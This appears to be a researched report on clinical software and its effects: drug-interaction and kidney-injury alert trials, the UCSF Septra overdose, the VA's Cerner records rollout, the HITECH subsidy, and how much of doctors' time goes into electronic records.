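Ordinary interaction alerts have a modest effect on prescribing and no proven effect on patients. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched more than three decades of research and found eight controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The odds ratio for the injuries the alerts targeted was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the alerts might have cut the odds of these injuries by 44% or raised them by 34%. Deaths were rare and did not differ significantly with or without alerts.

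*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. It covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts of every kind, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. But only 8 of the 13 randomised trials reported an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in 5 of 10 studies, and alerts that took account of laboratory results improved it in 9 of 11, possibly because they used a fact about the patient.

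A common remedy is to sort alerts into severity tiers, so that only the most dangerous drug pairs interrupt the doctor and the rest appear as passive notices or not at all. In one set of 50,788 interaction alerts, prescribers were more likely to accept the more severe ones (odds ratio 1.74). We would expect some of this difference even without tiers, because doctors already know some dangerous combinations. Tiers also depend on accurate grading, and the sources disagree about grades.

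At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors had to enter a password to override a drug interaction alert. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) analysed their responses in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. Villa Zapata and colleagues count 170 alerts in the year, of which doctors overrode 65%. That is between three and four alerts a week for the whole hospital, so volume is unlikely to explain the overrides. Doctors had presumably thought about some of the combinations and wanted them.

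Tailoring by role means showing a warning only to the person who can best act on it. Brigham and Women's, for example, showed its milder age warnings to the clinician who first ordered the drug, but not to colleagues who later renewed it or changed the dose. A hospital can also send warnings to pharmacists, who know more about interactions and can call the doctor about the few that matter. But doctors may then rely on pharmacists to catch problems, as Koppel's interviews in Philadelphia found junior doctors doing with allergy checks.

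The simplest remedy is to switch alerts off. Villa Zapata and colleagues describe a hospital where a panel of clinicians identified low-importance interaction warnings and refined the system accordingly. The number of alerts fell, but the researchers did not fully assess the effects on overrides or patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

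The 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates often stay high after a hospital cuts its alerts, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the cuts failed. Suppose that doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that everyone was dismissing. Doctors now override 400 of the remaining 500, so the override rate has fallen only from 90% to 80%, even though the hospital has halved the interruptions without losing any useful warnings. Knowing which alerts to remove is harder. The hospitals that left much of the Medi-Span database switched off also missed many of the dangerous orders in Leapfrog's test.

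### A nearly hard stop in Philadelphia

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried the opposite approach, a stronger alert, for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. He described the pair as "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so a stronger alert should have helped here if it was going to help anywhere.

According to Penn Medicine, a University of Pennsylvania team built a "nearly hard stop" that blocked orders combining two interacting drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The university's ethics board at first rejected a trial comparing this alert with the existing practice, in which a pharmacist warned the prescriber. Its members thought the alert was so obviously better that it would be unethical to assign anyone to the existing practice.

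The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of the two arrangements. They wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, which set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the nearly hard stops (111 of 194) and 13.5% of the alerts in the comparison group (20 of 148).

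The ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had experienced delays in getting a drug they needed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm.

Four delays after 194 alerts is about one in fifty. Whether the alert was worth those delays depends on how many patients it saved from bleeding, which the main result does not show. The measure of success also could not separate good decisions from bad ones, since a doctor who dropped an urgently needed antibiotic would count as having responded correctly. So the trial shows that a block changes behaviour far more than a warning does, and that some of the changes are mistakes. A false alarm that a doctor can easily override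 takes a few seconds to dismiss, but one that blocks the order can leave the patient untreated, much as the extra safety steps in Pittsburgh seem to have delayed urgent drugs.

The hospitals replaced the block with a telephone call from a pharmacist, who now contacts anyone ordering both drugs to discuss whether to change the order. About 300 patients a year still receive the combination, and some of them, such as people with HIV, have good reason to.

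### A kidney alert in six hospitals

Unlike Strom's trial, which measured what doctors ordered, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) measured what happened to patients. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, marked by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It causes no symptoms at first, and clinicians often miss it. Several US health systems and Britain's National Health Service had already introduced alerts for it, assuming that noticing it sooner would help.

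The trial enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March 2018 and December 2019. When a patient's creatinine rose far enough, the EHR randomly assigned the patient to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared each time a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the chart. It linked to a set of tests and had a button for adding the diagnosis to the patient's problem list. It did not recommend any treatment or point out drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Clinicians who said whether they agreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert again for 48 hours. In the usual care group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but showed nothing.

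Clinicians noticed the alerts. Within a day, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the usual care group, and they recorded a diagnosis of kidney injury for 70% and 63% respectively. But patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual care group.

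At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the usual care group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The higher mortality is hard to dismiss for several reasons. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before the alerts began at either of the two hospitals. Before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury there died, the same rate as in the usual care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the excess risk.

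However, the researchers grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results differed. There are 15 ways to choose two hospitals from six, and the worst-looking pair will often look bad by chance. The test across all six hospitals gave only borderline evidence of any difference (P = 0.05). The team also could not find a mechanism. Drugs, extra fluids, specialist consultations and the burden of other alerts, such as those for sepsis, did not explain the deaths. The researchers speculated that the pop-ups might have distracted staff from something more urgent or pushed them to act when they should have waited, and that larger hospitals might have had better safeguards against the resulting mistakes.

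Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is premature to blame non-teaching status. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which overstates their evidence. The results suggest that the alert did not help overall and may have killed people in some hospitals. That is enough reason to test such alerts before installing them, especially since the ethics boards had waived patients' consent for this trial because an alert seemed harmless.

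Later research has not settled the matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with fewer patients' kidney injuries getting worse. Study design matters here, as it did for order entry. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten non-randomised trials had found better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomised trials were less encouraging.

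Wilson's group also tested a more specific alert, which named the drugs that might be harming the patient's kidneys (*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). In the trial of more than 5,000 participants, the alert led clinicians to stop significantly more of the risky drugs, according to Zoler's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, a result that deserves the same caution as the deaths in the non-teaching hospitals. Still, it is plausible that a warning works better when it specifies what to change.

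### Letting a model choose the alerts

A statistical model might be able to predict which patients will benefit from an alert, which fixed rules cannot easily do. An earlier kidney alert trial by Wilson, at the University of Pennsylvania, found no overall effect among some 2,400 patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a second analysis of the same data that used uplift modelling, which estimates how much an alert would change each patient's outcome. The model predicted that older patients, women and people with lower creatinine at the start were most likely to benefit. A hospital could in principle show the alert only for these patients, but it would need a new trial to test the prediction.

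In *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021) used past records of patients on vitamin K antagonists, the group of blood thinners that includes warfarin. Their approach uses hospital data to filter alerts automatically, so a committee need not debate each pair of drugs.

How well such a filter works depends heavily on its training data. Past overrides are the easiest data to get, because the EHR logs every one. A model trained on them would learn to hide the alerts that doctors usually dismiss. That would have worked well for Brigham and Women's commercial kidney alerts. But in the outpatient study of kidney alerts, doctors dismissed 78% of alerts and reviewers approved only 29% of the sampled overrides, so the same method would have hidden many warnings that doctors should have heeded. Training on injuries avoids this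 problem but needs far more data, because injuries are rare and the intensive care reviewers could seldom be certain that a drug had caused them.

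## How screen design led to a 39-fold overdose and to lost orders

A doctor and a pharmacist at UCSF dismissed alerts about a 39-fold overdose of an antibiotic. Their patient, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia, survived. The overdose began with a field on the ordering screen that was easy to misread, although the software had not malfunctioned. It was a failure of usability, meaning how easily and safely people can do their work with a piece of software. Wachter's 2015 book, *The Digital Doctor*, gives separate chapters to the doctor, the pharmacist, the alerts, the robot that packed the tablets and the nurse who gave them.

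### From one tablet to 38½

Garcia had a rare immune disorder, took about a dozen drugs and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. One of his drugs was Septra, a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. His usual dose was one tablet, which contains 160 mg of trimethoprim.

Doctors often calculate children's doses by weight, so UCSF had set the dose field to milligrams per kilogram. The doctor first ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg for a boy of about 38.6 kg. The software rounded this to one 160 mg tablet, 17% less. Under hospital policy, the pharmacist could not accept an order that rounding had changed by more than 5%, so he asked the doctor to re-enter it as 160 mg. She typed 160 without noticing that the unit was still milligrams per kilogram.

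160 mg per kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

6,176 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.6 tablets

The software rounded the result to 38½ tablets. The tablet count matched the boy's weight in kilograms because the number she typed was also the strength of one tablet.

The number in the order was right and only the unit was wrong, so anyone who looked for 160 would have found it. Wachter made this point in a talk that Seegert reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*. He added that a handwritten order would have given only the drug's name, the number of pills and how often to take them. The Hospitalist instead blames one wrong number typed into a single field.

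The Epic EHR warned about the dose, but the doctor dismissed the alert, and so did the pharmacist when the order came back to him. Clinicians override most drug alerts, and nothing made this one stand out. According to Seegert, the software could not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one.

The order then went to a robot that UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million, and the robot packed exactly what the order specified. On his blog Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist as saying that the hospital had stopped checking the robot's work because it had paid so much for accuracy.

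The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for 10 months. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office*, she thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the screen confirmed the full dose. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research study. He swallowed all the tablets, and hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing.

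### Checks that relied on one another

The rounding rule was meant to catch small discrepancies. Because of it, the pharmacist sent back a harmless order that was 17% below the calculated dose, and the doctor's replacement was 3,750% too high. The doctor had reason to think of the second entry as a formality, because she and the pharmacist had already agreed on the dose. The pharmacist was then looking at an order he had requested himself.

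By the time the tablets reached Levitt, a doctor and a pharmacist had apparently approved them and a machine had sealed and labelled them. She still had doubts, and she used the barcode to find out whether the order made sense. But the scan only compared the packet with the order, which protects a patient from getting the wrong packet. The two matched because both contained the same mistake.

If three people each catch 90% of dangerous doses and work independently, only one dangerous dose in 1,000 reaches a patient. But if the second and third people assume that the first has already checked, the figure is closer to one in 10. More checks of this kind would help very little and might even make the first person less careful.

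Wachter uses the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. He said hospitals had expected technology to plug some of the holes, but it was also making new ones. At UCSF, each person's confidence came partly from the earlier steps, so the failures were less independent than the model may suggest.

Wachter also wants hospitals to let anyone "stop the line" without being punished. This might have helped Levitt, who had doubts but may have been reluctant to look incompetent, like other staff in such a position, but it would not have helped the doctor, who had no doubts. UCSF has since changed its software and procedures.

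Wachter still believes that computers make care safer overall, and a single case can't show how often such errors happen. The case is public because the hospital, its staff and Garcia's family allowed him to tell it. The physician-blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2015) gives them credit for this in *The downsides of automating health care*. Many hospitals would have kept it private, and some vendor contracts restricted what customers could show of faulty screens.

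### The unknown queue in Spokane

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cares for more than 9 million people. In 2018 it signed a contract to replace its 30-year-old EHR with one from Cerner, whose order entry software the Pittsburgh and Seattle children's hospitals had used. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. The Mann-Grandstaff medical centre in Spokane, Washington, was the first hospital to switch, in October 2020.

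*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General, explains how orders disappeared at the VA. A doctor who wanted a follow-up appointment or a scan had to choose a location from a drop-down list. Each type of order could go only to locations that Cerner had matched to it in the software. The list also showed unmatched locations, and nothing on the screen distinguished them from the matched ones.

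If the doctor chose an unmatched location, the software showed the order as successfully placed but put it in a list called the unknown queue. The clinic or laboratory received nothing, and the doctor got no alert. A VA leader compared this to a post office hiding undeliverable mail instead of returning it. Hospital staff could not open the queue, so a Cerner employee had to send them its contents.

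Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients had asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021 the total had passed 11,000, with 8,531 for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

VA clinicians then reviewed 1,286 cases for harm and found it in 149, or about one in nine.

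| Harm, as VA graded it | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A homeless veteran at risk of suicide missed a psychiatric follow-up, later called a crisis line with a razor in hand, and went into hospital |
| Moderate | 52 | A man with swollen legs never got compression stockings and needed urgent care |
| Minor | 95 | A man with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about his treatment |

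These grades may understate the harm. A doctor diagnosed the diabetic patient with kidney disease caused by his diabetes shortly before his delayed appointment. VA still graded the harm as minor, which it defines as no injury and no need for more care. It would be hard to prove that an earlier appointment would have protected his kidneys. The Inspector General's staff did not independently verify VA's figures.

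Finding the harm took two rounds of clinical review and more than 450 hours. A hospital leader estimated that staff spent another 597 hours reviewing and carrying out the orders. Staff had to cancel and re-enter each lost order.

The VA's old software would have alerted the doctor and prevented her from signing an invalid order. This hard stop carried much less risk than the block in Strom's warfarin trial, because nobody could have carried out an order with no valid destination anyway.

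### What the department and the vendor said

Donald Remy, then VA's deputy secretary, accepted the Inspector General's two recommendations but disputed much of the account. He wrote that orders go unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. He called the queue a deliberate safety net for orders that the software could not deliver, and the backlog "a shared failure of process, not technology". He thought the radiology orders should not count, because they were for walk-in patients and did not need scheduling. The other 2,512 had built up over six weeks in which staff did not manage the queue and Cerner did not remind them to.

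Remy had a point about the safety net, since storing an undeliverable order is better than deleting it. He reported that hospital leaders in the region wanted to keep the queue once they knew how to use it. His explanation of the backlog is weaker, because staff could not work through a list that they could not open. Blaming human error is also not very helpful when the screen offered doctors invalid choices and then confirmed them. VA OIG rejected his argument about radiology too, because staff had to deal with each of those orders.

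Cerner's representatives said every customer had the queue. Customers had been discussing problems with it on the company's user forum since at least 2014. The company maintained that a VA leader had approved the queue's use in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor both told investigators they had not known of it before the switch. One Cerner leader confirmed that the company did not communicate with VA about the queue for the first few months.

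Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. In June 2022 the head of the project told investigators that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 that morning. Part of the gap may be because the average of 28 was for Mann-Grandstaff alone, according to Remy's letter, while the 522 orders came from six medical centres. Even so, the problem had evidently spread to other centres with the software.

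### Harm and lost productivity at six sites

VA installed the EHR at four more sites in 2022. VA OIG (2024) told Congress that department leaders had gone ahead despite knowing about usability problems in Spokane. For example, changes to a patient's drug list did not reliably appear at the next appointment. The software also had 826 major incidents, including outages and slowdowns, between October 2020 and March 2024, according to the Inspector General's count cited in Federal News Network's *VA EHR to resume rollout in mid-2026, after clinicians see fewer crashes* (2024).

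By August 2025, VA had logged 4,601 cases of harm in which the EHR played a role, according to Donovan Smith and Butler's *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*. VA had graded 10 of these cases as catastrophic and 46 as major, and had confirmed that the software was a "potentially causal factor" in six deaths.

One of the dead was Raymond Sands, a 77-year-old veteran with metastatic lung cancer who needed antibiotics in 2022. When his wife called, a pharmacy employee checked the record and told her the antibiotics were in the mail. But the tracking number on the screen was for another veteran's parcel, and Sands's antibiotics were at a nearby VA pharmacy. He got antibiotics at a private hospital after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. Because of his cancer, it is impossible to know how much the delay mattered. VA's chief pharmacist in the area wrote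 that staff had reported the tracking error to Cerner more than once. As in Garcia's case, an employee relied on a screen that showed no sign of a problem.

VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz said that more than 99% of the logged cases involved no actual harm and that managers had told staff to flag every potential issue. If he is right, fewer than 47 of the 4,601 patients were harmed. But VA's own safety staff had graded 56 cases as major or catastrophic, categories that mean death or permanent loss of function. Broad reporting could well have inflated the number of minor cases, but it does not explain this discrepancy.

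The effect on productivity is also disputed. A 2024 internal VA study, which Donovan Smith and Butler obtained, found that primary care visits had fallen by 30% to 40% at the six hospital networks and had not recovered. A doctor in Oregon said she used to see 13 or 14 patients a day and could barely manage 10 after three years with the software. Kasperowicz replied that five of the six sites were more productive in September 2025 than in 2019. VA's measure combines providers' work with expenses, so it could improve even if doctors were still seeing fewer patients. The sites may also have recovered in the year between the two assessments.

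Some safeguards were unreliable. In September 2025, VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a tool that checked drug doses, because they could not tell which parts of its content were correct. The first report of the fault had come eight weeks earlier.

### The pause and the restart

VA stopped further installations in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the software was not meeting expectations. *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the period that followed as a "reset" to fix the first five sites. The one exception to the halt was a joint military and veterans' hospital in North Chicago, which switched in March 2024. VA had logged 48 safety events there by August 2025, one of them major.

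Installations resumed on April 11, 2026, at four sites in Michigan. VA claimed to have fixed hundreds of problems, according to MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues*. Neil Evans, the official in charge, had told lawmakers in 2025 that the new version was "entirely different" from the early ones, but two VA officials, speaking anonymously, told reporters Donovan Smith and Butler that it was essentially the same. Oracle declined to answer the reporters' specific questions and said it was proud to be helping VA finish the project.

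GAO's November 2026 testimony, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, reports that all 13 sites planned for the year switched within six months, while the first six sites took more than three years. VA plans 26 more in 2027. Its officials say that the Michigan hospitals are generally meeting their targets and can serve veterans about as well as before. These results are better than any from the early sites, but they come from VA's own measurements, and a survey of users is not finished. VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

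One recommendation was to independently assess how well the software works for clinicians in daily use. Harris says that, as of August 2026, VA had no plans to do this. The faster pace makes that omission more serious. Steven Braverman, chief operating officer of VA's health service until September 2025, told Donovan Smith and Butler that moving too quickly could make it harder to fix a problem at one hospital before it appeared at the next. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports an allegation that Oracle laid off an employee for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans.

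*Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) reports that the ceiling on Oracle's contract also rose, from $10 billion to $27 billion, in August 2026. Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's co-chief executive, had told senators in 2022 that the company would cover any costs above the original ceiling that came from performance and workflow problems. He has since argued that the project's wider scope justifies the increase, according to *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs* (Hughes, 2026). *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that VA now puts the cost of the whole project at $56.5 billion, which federal auditors have been unable to verify.

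### How common such failures are

Doctors elsewhere also find their software hard to use. In *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout Among US Physicians*, Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2020) asked 870 doctors to rate their EHRs on a standard ten-question scale. The average score was 45.9 out of 100, compared with 57 for Microsoft Excel and a typical score of about 68 across products of all kinds. These scores measure how usable doctors find the software, and software that is tedious to use can still be safe.

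For *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018) observed emergency doctors using the software at four sites, two with Epic and two with Cerner. At each site, 12 to 15 doctors placed the same set of orders for imaging, laboratory tests and drugs. The hardest task was prescribing a steroid at a dose that falls over several days. The share of doctors who got it wrong ranged from 16.7% at the best site to 50% at the worst. With so few doctors, one extra mistake changes a site's error rate by seven or eight percentage points, so the exact figures mean little. But sites with the same vendor's product also differed, which fits the Leapfrog finding that vendors explain only a small part of the variation in hospitals' safety scores.

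In *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Association With Patient Harm*, Howe, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched 1.735 million safety reports from 2013 to 2016, mostly from Pennsylvania, and found only 557 that explicitly suggested EHR usability had contributed to possible harm, about one in 3,100. The most common problems were with data entry and alerts, both of which contributed to Garcia's overdose.

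The true number is almost certainly higher. Staff file such reports voluntarily, and Howe and colleagues counted only those that named a vendor or product. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know that a badly designed field caused it, or may blame herself. By contrast, pharmacists in the 2017 study of reported ordering errors judged that order entry had contributed to 7% of them. Software is more likely to be involved in ordering errors than in other errors, but the pharmacists also looked for its role rather than relying on the reports to name it.

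VA's reporting form includes a question about whether an event involved an EHR and which one. That question, along with managers' instructions to flag everything, helps explain why six hospital networks logged about eight times as many cases as Howe and colleagues found in the whole Pennsylvania collection. But staff can't report errors they haven't noticed. The doctors in Spokane had no reason to report their lost orders, because their screens showed that the orders had gone through.

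## The US subsidy for health records and doctors' time

VA is paying for its new EHR as a single, very large customer. Elsewhere in the US, hospitals and clinics chose their own software, and the federal government paid them for using it under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009. Supporters expected this to raise productivity, meaning how much care staff can provide with a given amount of time and money, so the act became an expensive test of whether buying software is enough to do that.

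### The $81 billion forecast

The best-known forecast came from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated that electronic records could eventually save the US more than $81 billion a year. About $77 billion of this would come from efficiency, mainly through shorter hospital stays, less administrative work for nurses, and lower use of drugs and scans. Preventing adverse drug events would save about another $1 billion in hospitals and $3.5 billion outside them.

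To get these figures, the researchers collected reports of savings from organisations that already had the software, scaled them to other hospitals and practices, and simulated adoption rising to 90% over 10 or 15 years. They called the savings "potential", meaning that the systems would be connected to one another, widely adopted and used effectively. They said the estimates were not predictions.

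The forecast also depended on how they treated unfavorable findings. When a study found that software had no effect or made things worse, they assumed that the hospital had probably installed it badly or incompletely. In a footnote, they set aside Koppel's findings from Philadelphia, arguing that a redesigned process with modern software would avoid such errors. They also left out some possible savings, such as lower malpractice costs, so the forecast could have been more optimistic. Cerner was one of the project's five corporate sponsors.

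Their cost estimates now look optimistic. They assumed that doctors' practices would lose 15% of their productivity for three months, or just under 4% of a year's work. The VA's internal study found a much larger and longer-lasting drop in primary care visits.

Hillestad and colleagues also explained why doctors might not buy the software without financial help. The practice pays for it, but most of the savings go to insurers, including about $23 billion a year to Medicare, the federal programme for older people. A hospital that shortens stays or avoids admissions may lose income. If the savings were real, this was a reasonable argument for a subsidy.

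RAND reassessed the forecast seven years later in *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), which reports that the evidence on safety and efficiency was mixed and that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion. Spending might have risen even more without the software, so the rise does not refute the forecast. Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones, who wrote the reassessment, blamed slow adoption, software that was hard to use and poorly connected, and providers who had not reorganised their work. By their account, the conditions in the 2005 paper had not been met. Kellermann still believed in the technology's potential.

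### What the government paid for

In 2009, 12.2% of hospitals and 21.8% of office-based doctors used even a basic electronic record, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. HITECH offered them extra Medicare and Medicaid payments and later penalized those who did not take part. *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption*, Agha's doctoral thesis (2011), puts the projected cost of the payments at $30 billion over nine years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the net cost at $19 billion because it expected the software to reduce medical spending.

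To qualify, doctors had to show "meaningful use" of the software rather than just own it. The first rules, in 2011, required them to record smoking status, vital signs, and details such as race and preferred language for more than half of their patients, in coded fields that a computer could count. They also had to keep current lists of diagnoses, drugs and drug allergies, order some drugs on screen, and report quality measures to the government. They had to keep warnings about drug interactions and allergies switched on, although doctors were already overriding most of them.

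Some of this data entry had a clear clinical purpose, since software can warn about an allergy only if someone has recorded it. *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?* (2013) found that among Florida hospitals in 2010, the odds of an adverse drug event were 63% lower in those with all five core medication functions than in those with none. Only 10% of the hospitals had all five, and these early adopters may have been safer anyway, although the pattern also held among hospitals with below-average quality scores. Even if the functions caused the whole difference, the savings from fewer drug injuries would recover only 22% of the cost of the technology.

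By 2017, more than 95% of non-federal acute care hospitals had certified software, according to *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs*. Researchers still debate how much of the increase the subsidy caused. Either way, hospitals met RAND's condition of wide adoption. But the government had paid for the use of particular features, so a practice could collect the subsidy without reorganising its work or saving money.

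### Where the doctors' time went

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 doctors in four specialties for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of their office day face to face with patients and 49% on the EHR and desk work, or nearly two hours at the desk for every hour with a patient. The 21 doctors who kept diaries reported another one or two hours of work at night. The desk time includes paperwork, although people often quote the two-to-one ratio as if it were all screen time.

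Computer logs can cover many more days than an observer can. *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) used three years of logs from 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. The team calculated that a full-time doctor spent 355 minutes a day in the EHR, including 86 minutes outside clinic hours. Writing notes took 84 minutes, and the inbox, where doctors deal with test results, prescription renewals and patients' messages, took another 84. Reading earlier notes took an hour, entering orders took 43 minutes, and billing and coding took 14.

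These totals depend on several choices. Nearly three quarters of the doctors worked less than 90% of full time, so Arndt and colleagues scaled their hours up. They also had to guess when a doctor had left a chart open while examining the patient, and they stopped counting time after 90 seconds without activity. A student who watched 14 of the doctors found that they spent 40% of clinic time in the EHR, similar to the figure of about 45% from the logs.

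Neither study measured how long the same work took on paper, so neither can show how much time the software added. But some tasks had clearly moved to the doctor. Arndt and colleagues describe an X-ray that a doctor used to request aloud and now has to order on screen. This change may save a clerk's time but use more of a doctor's, which is a poor trade when doctors are scarce and expensive.

### The same software in other countries

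Three doctors who helped hospitals in the US and abroad launch EHRs noticed that colleagues in Australia and Singapore were excited about the software, while Americans rolled their eyes. Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note-taking* (2018) reports their finding that American notes were on average four times as long as those in other countries. Billing is a likely cause, because American insurers pay more for a more complex visit, and for many years a doctor had to justify the price by documenting enough of the patient's history and examination.

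A larger comparison by Holmgren and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much such rules might matter. It covered 371 health systems that used Epic's software in 2019, 23 of them outside the US. The table gives the average minutes a day that clinicians actively spent on each task. Most of these figures appear in ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries*.

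| Task | US | Other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Reading the record | 17.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| All active use | 90.2 | 59.1 | 31.1 |

Since everyone used Epic, the choice of product cannot explain the difference, although hospitals may have set it up differently. Even if American rules and habits caused the whole gap, they would account for only about a third of American screen time. Billing rules probably account for less than that, because notes make up only about a third of the gap. Those rules also do not obviously explain why an American clinician received 34 messages a day and a clinician abroad received 13. Holmgren and colleagues did not design their study to find the cause.

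Software produces much of the text in clinical notes. This may help explain why notes four times as long took only a third more time to write, although those two figures come from different studies. Templates supplied 55.9% of the note text that clinicians at an Oregon medical centre filed in 2018, and copying supplied another 14.7%, according to EHRIntelligence. Notes with more of this text were longer and more repetitive, so the next doctor to open the chart has to search for the few new sentences.

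A 2021 rule change provided a more direct test of the billing explanation. Doctors could now set the price of an office visit by the difficulty of their decisions or by the total time they spent, so they no longer needed to list as much history and examination, according to Healthcare Dive. EHRIntelligence's *EHR Clinical Note Length Continues to Grow Despite Coding Changes* describes an Epic analysis of 1.7 billion notes, in which average length rose by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023 while writing time fell by 11.1%. Another study found time savings of a few seconds, such as 12.6 for cardiologists and 6.6 in orthopedics, according to Medical Economics. Old templates and habits may have kept notes long even after the rules changed, and the pandemic makes any comparison with 2020 difficult. Still, if billing rules were the main cause of long notes, we would expect the change to have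 had a bigger effect.

Doctors in Britain's tax-funded health service do not bill patients' insurers for each visit, but they also spend much of their day on administration. *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, a 2025 study of hospital doctors in training, found that they spent four hours on administration for every hour with patients. Doctors using electronic records spent 44.1% of their time on tasks that involved no patient and did not require a doctor, compared with 37.3% for those using paper. Most of the burden was therefore present with paper records too, and if the software caused the difference, it added about 16 minutes to each four-hour observation.

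### Spending, billing and deaths

Agha (2014), in *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality*, looked for savings by comparing hospitals before and after they adopted electronic records or decision support, using 2.5 million Medicare admissions between 1998 and 2005. Billed charges rose by 1.3% after adoption, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). In the thesis version, Agha also found no significant change in the length of hospital stays, although RAND had expected shorter stays to be among the largest sources of savings.

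In the thesis, mortality fell by 0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 points to a rise of 0.30. Complications, adverse drug events and readmissions did not improve significantly either. The data are from before HITECH and cover only the first five years after adoption, so later software or longer experience might have produced better results.

The expected saving on tests is also doubtful. *Electronic Health Records and the Frequency of Diagnostic Test Orders* (2017) found that doctors with EHRs ordered more tests than doctors without them, even though seeing earlier results should help doctors avoid repeating tests. EHRs may have made ordering easier, or the doctors who had them may have treated patients who needed more tests.

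Charges can rise without patients receiving more care. UMass Amherst describes a study of 3.5 million Medicare audits in which hospitals that adopted computerised order entry had fewer underpayments, which fell by an average of 49.6% at for-profit hospitals. Better records apparently let hospitals bill for work they had previously done without full payment. That is fair to the hospitals, but it costs Medicare money that RAND had expected it to save.

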